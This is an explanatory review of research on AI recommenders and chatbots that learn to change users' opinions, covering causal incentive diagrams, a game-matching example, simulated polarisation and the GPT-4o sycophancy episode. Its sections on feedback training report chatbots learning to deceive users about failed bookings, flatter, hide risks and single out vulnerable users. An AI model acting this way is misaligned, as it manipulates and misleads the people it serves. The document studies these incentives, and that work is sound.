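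A designer could try to limit the impact by subtracting a penalty from the score when the user's opinions move away from the baseline. But the user's opinions would then affect the score again, which would give the agent an instrumental control incentive to keep those opinions where they are.

Whether an influence counts as instrumental can also depend on how an analyst draws the diagram. Carey discusses Q-learning, in which a program learns from experience how much reward to expect from each action in each situation, then chooses the action with the highest estimate. If the analyst treats the whole program as the agent and its real reward as the utility, the diagram may have a path from the action through the next situation to the reward. If the analyst treats only the final choice as the agent and the learned estimate as its utility, that path disappears, and the influence on the next situation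 becomes a side effect. The program behaves the same under both diagrams, and Carey warns that harmful influence may still be finely tuned to the program's objective.

The click model with the 77 per cent figure has the same problem. The model learned from users whose opinions had changed, so the program chooses the posts that change opinions, even though no arrow leads from the user's later opinions to the model's score.

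### The sword and the mace

Carey and colleagues had already warned that the lack of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable can act as a proxy for it. Armstrong and Gorman developed this problem into an objection. In their example, a program in a mobile game chooses an opponent for each new player to increase the player's spending. It can do this by choosing a skilled opponent with an expensive weapon. The new player loses, concludes that the weapon made the difference, and buys one.

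The company wants to stop the program from distorting the player's ranking of the weapons. It therefore scores each opponent by how much the player would spend if that ranking stayed as it was originally, but everything else, including the player's knowledge of how to play, were as it would be after the match.

In the first version of the example, the opponent carries either a plain longsword or a flashy, more expensive sword. The two are equally good, and new players know this. Whichever sword they see, they learn that swords are useful, so K is the same in both cases. But a player who loses to the flashy sword comes to overrate it. If the longsword costs 5 and the flashy sword costs 20, the program with R frozen predicts that the player will buy the longsword whichever opponent it chooses. Both opponents therefore score 5, and the program gains nothing by choosing the flashy sword. It might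 still choose that sword, because the scores are tied. Armstrong and Gorman also mention that freezing often still permits bad policies and only removes part of the incentive towards them.

In the second version, a flashy mace replaces the flashy sword. The mace and the longsword are again equally good, but players use them differently. A player who loses to a mace starts to learn how to use one, so seeing the mace changes both R and K. Suppose the mace costs 20. The company's data then contain only the first two cases below, but the program needs a prediction for the third.

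| Opponent's weapon | Knowledge K | Ranking R | Player's spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Sword skills | Original | 5 |
| Mace | Mace skills | Favours the mace | 20 |
| Mace | Mace skills | Original | Never observed |

One model that fits the data uses R to predict spending. It predicts 5 for players with the original ranking and 20 for players who favour the mace. It therefore predicts 5 in the missing case, and freezing R works as intended. Another model fits the data equally well but uses K. It predicts 5 for players with sword skills and 20 for players with mace skills, so it predicts 20 in the missing case. A program with this model will show every new player the mace, as it would have done without the remedy.

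A model can also use both variables. Let w be the weight it puts on K, leaving a weight of 1 − w on R, and let k and r equal 1 if the player's knowledge or ranking has shifted to the mace and 0 if it has not. The predicted spending is

5 + 15 × [w × k + (1 − w) × r]

For any w between 0 and 1, this formula gives 5 after a match against the longsword and 20 after a match against the mace, so it fits all the observed data. Freezing R sets r to 0. The longsword still scores 5, but the mace scores 5 + 15w, so any positive weight on K gives the mace the higher score. With w = 0.1, the scores are 5 and 6.5. The program now gains a tenth as much from showing the mace as it did before, but a program that maximises its score will still show the mace to every player, and the players will still spend 20.

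Reducing the advantage does help if manipulation has a drawback. Suppose some players quit after losing to the mace, which costs the company an average of 2 per player, and the score includes this cost. The program then shows the mace only if 15w is more than 2, so the weight w must be above about 0.13. Manipulation also had a drawback in Holtman's panda example, because the first panda link was less likely to get a click than a cat link.

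The data do not determine w, so it depends on the learning method. Ridge regression, a common statistical method that penalises large weights, splits the weight equally between two inputs that always change together. This would make w about 0.5 and give the mace a score of about 12.5. Measurement errors could increase the weight on K. The game can record how a player fights, but the company would have to estimate how the player ranks weapons. If that estimate is poor, K may predict spending better than the estimate does, even if R is what causes players to buy the mace.

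Armstrong and Gorman trace the problem to mutual information, the statistical dependence that lets one variable predict another. In the version with two swords, K is the same for everyone and so contains no information about R, but in the version with the mace, K reveals R exactly. If half the players see each weapon, K and R share one bit of mutual information, the maximum for two variables with two values each. The dependence will usually be weaker, but they argue that there is generally no reason to expect freezing R to remove the link between manipulative actions and high predicted spending.

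The news app could have the same problem. Suppose its company keeps scoring articles by a reader's January interest in football but lets the model use the reader's current knowledge of the league. Readers who know the league tend to click on football articles, partly because they care about football, so the model may use knowledge as a substitute for interest. A program that plans ahead could then raise its score by showing the reader enough football to teach them about the league, even though the January interest stays fixed. The model could use recent reading history in the same way.

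### When the missing case is rare

A company with many players might eventually observe the missing case. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who ignores how powerful weapons are. Losing to the mace leaves the artist's ranking unchanged, but the artist buys the mace because it looks good. The program would then use this artist's behaviour to decide how to treat everyone.

Suppose the company shows the mace to 100,000 players and only ten keep their original ranking. Six of the ten buy the mace and four buy the longsword, so their average spending is 14. If the program relies on this average, it scores the mace at 14 and the longsword at 5, so it shows the mace to every new player. If all ten had bought the longsword, both weapons would have scored 5 and the remedy would have worked. The outcome depends on ten unusual people, and their reasons for keeping the original ranking may also affect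 what they buy.

A learning program could instead estimate the missing case from more common ones. Armstrong and Gorman expect such estimates to favour the actions that were best before the company froze R, because those actions occur with high spending in almost all the data. They conclude that if R and K share information, freezing R will generally either fail to stop the manipulation or make the program unpredictable.

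Sometimes the missing case is common. In the panda example, the program needs the chance that a user with unchanged opinions clicks a panda link. Every user whose first link is a panda link provides evidence about this, because they choose whether to click before the post can change their mind. But in the game, the purchase comes after the match, which changes the player's ranking and knowledge together. Freezing is therefore more promising where a company can observe what people choose before the agent has influenced them. The game company could try to create such data by, for example, teaching some players to use the mace in a tutorial that does not make it look better than the longsword. However, a tutorial might affect spending in other ways, and it could be hard to teach someone to use a weapon without changing their opinion of it.

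### Replies to the objection

Tom Everitt, replying to Armstrong and Gorman, agreed that an agent with no control incentive on a variable may still influence it as a side effect of pursuing its objective, especially if the variable and the utility are statistically dependent. He said that the concept of a control incentive captures only the agent's instrumental goals, meaning the variables that it could be useful for the agent to control. He and his co-authors had therefore changed the term to "instrumental control incentive" in the 2021 version of their paper.

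Armstrong answered that the problem was more dangerous than that. With mutual information, an agent can learn to behave as if it were specifically manipulating the variable, so the remedy does not seem to work as intended.

Everitt's reply successfully defends the definition. The graphical test is a theorem about paths in a diagram, and another commenter noted that the objection does not seem to challenge it. But Armstrong is right that "side effect" can understate the problem. An ordinary side effect might push the player's ranking in any direction, whereas the program in the mace example pushes it in the direction that makes the player spend more. It makes the same choices as a program that manipulates players for profit. Everitt agreed that there might be "interesting subtleties" here. Carey's later discussion of Q-learning similarly allows for harmful influence that is tuned to the objective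 without being instrumental in the diagram.

Holtman found it unclear whether the example's supposed harm was that players spent more money or that the program distorted their ranking of weapons. He also objected that the diagram left out a direct arrow from the choice of opponent to spending. Without that arrow, the diagram implies that an opponent can affect spending only through the player's ranking and knowledge. But an opponent who steals all of a player's possessions would also cause the player to spend money on replacements.

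Holtman therefore redrew the diagram with the direct arrow and another showing how knowledge and the ranking are connected. He distinguished the real world from a "planning world", a model in which the program chooses its best action as if the ranking could not change. The program then takes that action in the real world. In the redrawn diagram, freezing the ranking removes the instrumental control incentive on it, but the program still has an incentive to increase spending and can still change the ranking. Holtman prefers to say that such designs suppress an incentive rather than remove it, because the agent may have other, indirect incentives.

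This clarifies what the remedy is supposed to achieve, but the program still has to learn what a player with mace skills and the original ranking would buy, using data in which skills and rankings always change together.

Another proposal is to freeze both R and K. This sets k and r to 0 in the formula above, so the mace loses its advantage and scores 5, the same as the longsword. The commenter who suggested this thought it would probably work if the choice of opponent also affected spending in some other way. Otherwise, every opponent would get the same score, and the program would have no basis for choosing between them.

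Holtman replied that the number of nodes on a route depends on how much detail the modeler chooses to draw. Adding a node partway along an arrow, or collapsing a path into a single arrow, does not change the model's predictions. A direct arrow from opponent to spending may therefore hide another variable that shares information with the player's ranking, such as how exciting the player found the match.

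The program's own choice of opponent can also act as a proxy. Suppose that the model gives a weight of a to the opponent's weapon, b to the player's knowledge and c to the player's ranking, with a + b + c = 1. Let m equal 1 if the opponent carries the mace and 0 otherwise. The predicted spending is then

5 + 15 × (a × m + b × k + c × r)

This also fits all the observed data. If both knowledge and ranking are frozen, the mace scores 5 + 15a, which is still higher than the longsword's score if a is positive. The company cannot freeze the choice of weapon, because that is what the program has to decide. The company could leave the weapon out of the model, but it would then have to be sure that the weapon affects spending only through variables it has already listed.

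Freezing the ranking R and the knowledge K together could work if the other routes vary independently of the weapon. If some thieves carry swords and others carry maces, the company can learn how theft affects spending without relying on the weapon. But the program might then match new players with thieves, because players would spend money to replace what they lost. Freezing R and K does not prevent this harm, so Holtman's question about what the company wants to prevent matters.

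Holtman added that a designer could keep finding and freezing more variables, and each step would make the program less able to increase spending. He thought it would be simpler in practice to choose opponents at random. That would stop the program from selecting opponents who distort a player's ranking, though some players would still meet one by chance. The equivalent for a news app would be to choose articles at random, which would defeat much of the purpose of a recommender.

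Armstrong and Gorman describe another approach, which does not require a complete list of variables. In earlier work on making agents indifferent to an event, Armstrong had the agent plan as if a random future event would have a particular outcome. Because the event is random and in the future, it shares no information with anything the agent can affect now, so no other variable can act as a proxy for it. A user's later preferences lack this property because they depend on what the agent shows the user. To use this method, a company would have to find a suitable random event to stand in for those preferences, and Armstrong and Gorman do not propose one.

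## What happens when the objective is updated from users the agent has changed

A frozen preference model keeps serving tastes that users have outgrown, so a company may prefer to refit it to recent data. But the recommender may have changed the users who produced that data, so a change that the original score did not record can raise the score after refitting.

### How the loop closes

Suppose the news app's company now refits its click model every two months. With invented figures for the reader's later behaviour, the loop runs as follows:

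1. The program fills the front page with five football articles, for a score of 5 × 0.30 = 1.5 predicted clicks.
2. The reader's interests narrow towards football.
3. The reader now opens 40 per cent of football articles (up from 30) and 8 per cent of science articles (down from 15), and the app records these clicks.
4. The company refits the click model to the new record.
5. The same front page now scores 5 × 0.40 = 2.0, and science articles are even less likely to appear on it.

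The refitted model depends on the reader's interests, even though nobody added a variable for them, because it is fitted to clicks that depend on those interests. The causal influence diagram now has a path from the articles to the reader's later interests, then to the new click record, the updated model and the later score.

If the program maximises only today's score, the narrowing of the reader's interests is still a side effect, although each update can strengthen it. If it maximises its total score over a year, the diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on those interests, because narrowing them in January raises the score from March onwards.

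### A reward function that can change

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The standard model is a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in a state s, the program takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state s′ with a probability that depends on s and a. A reward function R(s, a, s′) scores each step and never changes.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that last assumption. Their Dynamic Reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, adds a parameter θ for the user's preference state, in which they include beliefs and emotions. The program's action can now change both the world and the user, with probability

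T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t)

The reward function becomes R_θ, so the same step can be good under one value of θ and bad under another.

In the main example, an AI system can expose a user called Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially rates exposure at −100. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates further exposure at +100. If the system stops, he returns to his original state. The table shows the total for exposing Bob at every step, assuming that doing nothing in his original state is worth 0.

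| Number of steps | Each step scored by Bob's preferences at that step | Every step scored by Bob's original preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 |
| 2 | 0 | −200 |
| 3 | 100 | −300 |
| 10 | 800 | −1,000 |

When each step is scored by Bob's preferences at that step, exposing him breaks even after two steps and is the best policy over any longer period. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on clicks use roughly this objective, since each click reflects the user's preferences at the time. A company that frequently refits a reward model also comes close to this objective.

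Ratings given at the end of an interaction can favour influence even sooner. If Bob judges the first exposure after it has changed him, he gives it +100, so the agent gains from influencing him after a single step. Carroll and colleagues see a similarity to the usual way of training chatbots, in which people compare answers after reading them.

Scoring by Bob's original preferences would protect him, but only if the company learned them before he changed. If it first fits its model when Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, the policy that scores best will keep him one. If he returned to his earlier views, the system would influence him to become a conspiracy theorist again. Retraining may not fix this, because Bob will tell the company that he wants to stay as he is. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing which of a user's preferences should count, and find flaws in all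 of them.

### Longer and shorter horizons

An agent's horizon is the number of steps over which it maximises reward. Researchers had disagreed on whether a short or a long horizon is safer, and Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by separating three effects.

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If changing a user's mind takes ten conversations, an agent that optimises over only five cannot learn to do it.

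A longer horizon also gives influence more time to increase total reward. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple class of DR-MDPs with two possible preference states, no randomness and no way to reverse the change. If each step is scored by the preferences the user has at that step, and the long-run average reward after influencing the user is higher than the best average available without it, then every optimal policy influences the user over a long enough horizon. This is because the reward lost in bringing about the change is limited, while the advantage grows with every later step. For example, if the agent loses 1,000 points by bringing about the change and then gains one extra point per step, it makes up the loss after 1,000 steps.

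However, a longer horizon can lead an agent to account for costs that it would miss with a short one. Clickbait gets more clicks today but lowers users' trust in the recommender, so they click less later. An agent that plans only one step ahead chooses clickbait every time, whereas one that plans further ahead may avoid it. Carroll and colleagues report that this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

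Changing the horizon therefore cannot remove every incentive to influence users. A short horizon helps when the benefits of influence come late, as with Bob, and a long one helps when the costs come late and lower the score. If the user's new preferences make a harmful change look good, a longer horizon won't reveal the harm.

### Selection can undo a short horizon

It can be hard to keep an agent's horizon short. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied agents designed to ignore the future. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm itself causes. A recommender might cause one by driving some users away, or by changing what the remaining users click on. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive to cause such a shift "hidden" if the agent would not learn to act on it, however much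 it trained.

In the first of two small tests, a program predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the intended solution is to predict zero for both. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. That prediction adds at least 0.25 to the average squared error now and removes the other number's variance from the error in the next round. If that variance is more than 0.25, the program can do better overall by making the less accurate prediction now.

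The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that a program plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round than cooperating, but it lowers the next round's reward by a full point. A program that considers only the current reward should defect, so a program passes the test if it defects.

Ordinary learning algorithms almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many programs side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of programs from the best-performing fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as learning speed. With large populations, the programs often failed. Each program still learned only from its immediate results, but the selection step favoured programs whose earlier choices had made their later task easier. Selecting more often made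 failures more common.

Q-learning also failed without population-based training, in three of five runs of the prisoner's dilemma, even though it gave future rewards no weight. It usually repeated its previous move, so it tended to cooperate in rounds that followed cooperation, where rewards were higher. The program therefore attributed the benefits of the earlier move to the current one.

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping, which moves each program to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a program gives up reward to improve its environment, the next program there gets the benefit. In both tests, context swapping reduced the failures nearly to the level of ordinary algorithms, but the programs still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time when there were ten of them and selection followed every step.

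A later experiment simulated a news recommender. Showing a user type an article always increased its interest in that topic, and user types that liked the top article came back more often. In 20 trials, population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests faster and by more. Compared with ordinary recommenders of the same accuracy, those trained this way changed users more when accuracy was above 60 per cent and less when it was lower. Context swapping did not work well in this simulation.

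The simulated users' interests changed because a rule in the program made them change. The experiment therefore shows that a training method can increase such changes, but it does not estimate how easily real people change.

Ordinary business decisions could have a similar effect. Suppose a company trains 20 versions of its news program to maximise today's clicks, then each month keeps the versions with the most clicks. A version that has made its readers more predictable has an advantage, even though none of the 20 plans beyond today. Rotating the versions among groups of readers would be equivalent to context swapping.

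### Polarising simulated readers

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied a recommender that plans ahead. They define user tampering as a recommender manipulating users' opinions to increase later engagement. To test whether a trained recommender exploits user tampering, they compare its policy with the one the same training would have produced if recommendations could not change users. If the two policies recommend something different in any situation, the recommender exploits user tampering.

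In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a recommender makes 30 recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. There are five kinds of user. The "strong left" user, for example, initially clicks on left-wing articles with probability 0.4 and on centrist or right-wing articles with probability 0.1. Whenever a partisan user sees an article from the opposing side, they become more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a maximum probability of 0.75. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on studies of social media in which exposure to opposing views made people more polarised, but they acknowledge that the rule is greatly simplified.

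The recommender learns by Q-learning and receives one point per click. Its inputs are how many articles it has shown from each source and how many the user clicked. No variable represents the user's opinions or the recommender's effect on them.

With left-wing users, the trained recommender nevertheless settled on a strategy with three phases:

- In roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed mostly centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the user's leaning.
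- In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing articles, although these users rarely clicked on them.
- In the second half it showed mostly left-wing articles, which the users now clicked on more often.

This can get the recommender more clicks. If it showed the strong-left user thirty left-wing articles and nothing changed, the expected number of clicks would be 30 × 0.4 = 12. If eight right-wing articles were enough to raise the click probability to its maximum of 0.75, the expected number over thirty articles would be 8 × 0.1 + 22 × 0.75 = 17.3.

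The recommender used this strategy in reverse on right-wing users. It had no way to polarise centrists and mostly followed their original preferences. These results came from 10,000 test sessions for each kind of user. The recommender also used the strategy on four kinds of user that were not in the training data.

A much simpler program earned similar rewards. It chose sources at random for the first third of the session and then kept recommending the one with the most clicks per article. Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that a recommender can learn to polarise users even when another policy would earn about as much. But the comparison is imperfect, because about a third of the simple program's random choices would show a partisan user the opposing side, which would also polarise them.

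In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, as in the news simulation by Krueger and colleagues, preferences changed because the researchers had written a rule that changed them. Kasirzadeh and Evans say their result shows what is possible more than how tampering would look on a real platform. Later experiments used chatbots instead of recommenders.

### Training chatbots on ratings from users

Companies can train chatbots on users' own ratings as well as on judgements from paid annotators. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, simulated this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that its developer had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot to produce more answers like those with good ratings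 and fewer like those with bad ones, then collected ratings for the new version. They used four settings:

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as to use drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a ticket | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed | To claim success, or to discourage the user from booking |
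| Advice on a risky action | The user taking the action and enjoying it | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. The same happened with another family of models, Gemma-2, including its 27-billion-parameter version.

Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users reward harmful answers. Even when just 2 per cent of users did so, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them. It scored no differently from the original chatbot on standard tests for sycophancy, meaning flattery and excessive agreement.

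Adding safety examples to the training data improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests but did little to help in the therapy setting, even when the examples made up three quarters of the data. Another remedy used a second model to remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success, but it learned instead to talk users out of booking, for example by mentioning bad weather.

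Most of these experiments are about ratings, not changed preferences. The therapy and politics users already had the wishes and opinions that the chatbot endorsed, and the booking users only acquired a false belief. The advice setting comes closest to changing preferences, since users were unsure at first and the chatbot's answers affected what they did. But the simulation dictated that they would enjoy the harmful action, which Williams and colleagues call unrealistic. Conversations also lasted only one or two exchanges and began from situations written in advance, so although the chatbot changed in response to its users, no user carried a change into the next round.

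Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps. Harmful behaviour did not increase significantly, but training was unstable, so they attribute the lack of a significant increase to their method's weakness rather than to any safety advantage of long horizons.

### How much does feedback contribute to sycophancy?

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives a condition under which training on people's preferences makes a chatbot more sycophantic. When a user states a belief in a prompt, a small amount of training makes the chatbot more likely to endorse it if the answers that endorse it have a higher average reward than those that do not.

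Suppose that 40 per cent of a chatbot's answers endorse the belief, and that their average reward is 0.5 higher than that of the other answers. The covariance between endorsement and reward is then 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.12. If training multiplies the probability of each answer by e raised to half its reward, the first-order increase in endorsement is half the covariance, or 6 percentage points, which brings it to about 46 per cent. This can happen without the chatbot having information about any particular user and without anyone's preferences changing.

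Feedback may not be the main cause, though. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) concludes that sycophancy arises mostly before preference training, when a model learns to predict text and then to imitate example answers. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed. One research group found sycophancy in models that had only learned to predict text, but another analysis did not find it in OpenAI's models at that stage. An analysis of a large set of human judgements found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred.

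These findings are compatible, since a model can acquire a tendency early and feedback can then strengthen it. But they mean that sycophancy on its own is weak evidence of a feedback loop. Williams and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the same chatbot before and after training on ratings.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a real example, an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI released the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April.

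OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news summary of the company's account, this weakened the influence of other reward signals. Tests before release did not detect the problem. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but the company released it because users in a trial had rated it well. User approval therefore helped both to train the model and to justify its release.

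In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how users' interactions with ChatGPT change over time. This resembles the clickbait example, in which a short horizon leaves out a later harm. A longer horizon might have helped if users had grown tired of the flattery, but not if they had come to want more of it.

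The episode shows that optimising real users' ratings can make a chatbot worse by its developer's own standards. It is not evidence that users' preferences changed, and the full update was available for only about three days before the withdrawal began. But ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had received five major updates since its launch, according to Willison (2025), a software developer. The rating data for each update can come from people who have spent months using the previous version.

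### When model and users both adapt

The newest theoretical work covers both how users change the model and how the model changes users. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026), users select the outputs they like from a generative model, and the developer retrains the model on those outputs. At the same time, users' preferences drift towards what the updated model produces. This drift is an assumption of the mathematical model.

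A simplified example, with invented numbers, shows how such a loop could hide the change. Place the user's original taste at 0 and the chatbot's style at 1. In each round, the company moves the chatbot 10 per cent of the way towards the user's current taste, and the user's taste moves 2 per cent of the way towards the chatbot's current style. The gap shrinks by 12 per cent per round, so after 20 rounds only about 8 per cent of it remains. Eventually the two meet at

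0.02 / (0.10 + 0.02) ≈ 0.17

The company would see its chatbot fit the user better with every update until the fit was perfect, but about a sixth of the original gap would have closed because the user changed. If the company moved the chatbot 50 per cent of the way each round, the user would end up at only about 0.04, because the chatbot would adapt before the user had moved far. Fast updates can therefore reduce accidental drift, but they can also give an agent that plans ahead a reason to cause drift deliberately.

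Data from outside the loop can also help. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) examines language models that developers repeatedly retrain on a mixture of real text and text from earlier models. A relatively small share of real text is enough to stabilise training. In the simplest case, if 10 per cent of each new dataset comes from a fixed source, the model's distance from that source shrinks by 10 per cent per round, leaving about 12 per cent of the original distance after 20 rounds. This works because the source stays fixed. New ratings from a chatbot's own users would not provide a fixed source if the chatbot had changed their preferences, even though the ratings come from real people.

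Evidence from actual conversations is limited. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that feedback loops between people and language models can entrench false beliefs across a population. It supports this with a mathematical model and simulations in which people's knowledge and values become less diverse. It also analyses WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and finds that the range of concepts in them fell around the release of new model versions. The paper describes this as partial support for its hypothesis. However, the range of concepts does not directly measure preferences, and it might also have fallen because new versions attracted different users or led people to use the chatbot for different tasks.

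### Loops that need no retraining

A loop can form within a single conversation. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) models a user who writes a prompt, reads the answer and writes another prompt. The first prompt depends only on the user, but every later one also depends on what the chatbot has already written. An early answer can therefore affect the rest of the conversation even if the chatbot stays the same. The user's behaviour changes in this model, but that may not reflect a change in preferences.

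Memory lets the loop continue across conversations. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes an assistant that extracts notes about a user's preferences from recent dialogue and stores them. For each new question, it retrieves the most relevant notes and adds them to the prompt. It treats the user's next message as a weak rating and uses it to update a numerical profile of the user. Part of this profile resets after each session, and the rest persists.

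Suppose such an assistant persuades a user to try day trading, and the user's next messages are enthusiastic. The assistant might store a note that the user likes risky investments and retrieve it the next time they ask about savings. The note may be accurate by then, but it doesn't record that the assistant helped create the preference. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), a position paper, uses the term "preference laundering" for a system that gradually moves users' preferences towards its own objectives while appearing to serve them. The paper argues that this could happen but provides no data.

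Users can sometimes steer the loop themselves. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user who deliberately decides whether to start on an item but then continues on impulse. One example is a person who wants calm music while working but also loves a distracting singer. Suppose they play ten songs in a row whenever they accept the singer, but only four when they accept calm music. An algorithm that maximises listening time will recommend the singer unless the person accepts those recommendations less than 40 per cent of the time.

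A user who refuses gives up music they would have enjoyed in order to get better recommendations later. Shirali proves that this is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead. The others end up following the algorithm's objective. Adding a button that takes some effort to press and signals that the user does not want an item can greatly reduce how far ahead users need to look. In this model, users' interests stay fixed throughout a session and only their behaviour adapts. A user whose interests did change might no longer have any reason to refuse.

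## Measured changes in people who use AI systems

Unlike simulations, studies of real people can test whether and how much AI systems change attitudes. Researchers often report these changes in standard deviations, which measure how much participants' answers vary. If answers follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.1 standard deviations moves a person from the middle of the group to about the 54th percentile, 0.2 to the 58th, and 0.5 to the 69th.

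The best evidence about effects that a learned objective does not record would come from systems that nobody designed to change attitudes. Most of the experiments did not test such systems. In the writing experiments, researchers told the assistant which side to argue, and in some of the feed experiments they wanted to make users less hostile to political opponents. Studies of X's own feed and of ordinary conversations with the chatbot Claude come closer to testing such systems.

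### Writing with an opinionated assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early large language model, which had hidden instructions to praise social media for one group and criticise it for the other. The task took about six minutes on average.

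The assistants shifted the opinions in people's posts by about 0.5 standard deviations. Convenience explains part of this, since people who finished quickly followed the assistant more closely, but those who wrote for four to six minutes still shifted by 0.34. In a survey after the task, 45 per cent of people with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who wrote alone. This is a shift of 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical assistant shifted answers by 0.19 in the other direction. People's survey answers moved less than half as far as their posts, so a company that judged its users' opinions by what they wrote with its assistant would overestimate the change.

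Few participants noticed the influence. Even when the assistant argued against their own view, only 30 per cent recognised that its suggestions were unbalanced, and about 20 per cent thought it had affected their argument.

Jakesch and colleagues waited until the end to ask people what they had believed before the task, because stating an opinion earlier might have committed people to it. They found that the assistant had shifted these answers too, by 0.14 standard deviations. A company that wants to use a frozen preference model therefore cannot rely on users to remember their original preferences.

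The researchers made the assistants strongly one-sided to find out how much influence was possible. The results therefore show what such an assistant can do in one short session, not what a typical one does. The researchers did no later survey to check whether the change lasted.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes a larger follow-up by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, who ran two experiments with 2,582 participants in total and recorded some opinions in advance. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Those whose assistant favoured testing ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote alone. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30 per cent who accepted none of the suggestions. Another group read the assistant's arguments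 as a list before writing, which had a weaker effect.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Their opinions moved towards the assistant's side, while the control group's did not. Warning people about the bias beforehand or telling them about it afterwards made no difference. Both experiments measured only short-term effects.

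*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how a person could change their mind without accepting anything they disagree with. Its participants adopted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had chosen which ideas they considered, so a writer can judge every suggestion fairly and still end up with a one-sided set of reasons. The paper does not claim to have established cause and effect.

Opinions can also shift when people only read AI-generated text. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports an experiment in which 2,004 people viewed mock search results on publicly debated issues. People who saw an AI-generated summary reported attitudes, intentions and policy support closer to the summary's position than people who saw no summary did. Placing the summary at the top of the page instead of the middle strengthened the effect on attitudes, but not on intentions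 or policy support.

None of these surveys clearly shows whether beliefs or values changed. Someone might favour fracking more because they now believe it is safer, or because they now care more about cheap energy than about the landscape. In the first follow-up experiment, the list of arguments had less effect than the assistant, which suggests that new information does not explain the whole effect. But this difference is not evidence that people's values changed, because they may pay more attention to an argument that appears while they are writing.

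### Switching a feed algorithm on and off

In 2023, users of X could choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed recent posts from accounts they followed, while the algorithmic feed added posts from other accounts and changed the order. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to one of the feeds for about seven weeks and paid them to stay on it. X was not involved in the study. Of the 4,965 people in the final sample, about 85 per cent said they had mostly or always kept to their assigned feed.

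Before the experiment, about three quarters of participants used the algorithmic feed and the rest used the chronological one, so Gauthier and colleagues could separately measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off. The table gives both effects in standard deviations, compared with people who kept their original feed. Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the opposing one.

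| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching the algorithm off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low well-being | +0.03 | +0.01 |

Only the first four effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant. For example, 25 per cent of people who switched to the algorithm considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the change. Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect. A lack of data does not explain this, because that comparison included about 3,800 people,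 three times as many as the comparison for switching it on.

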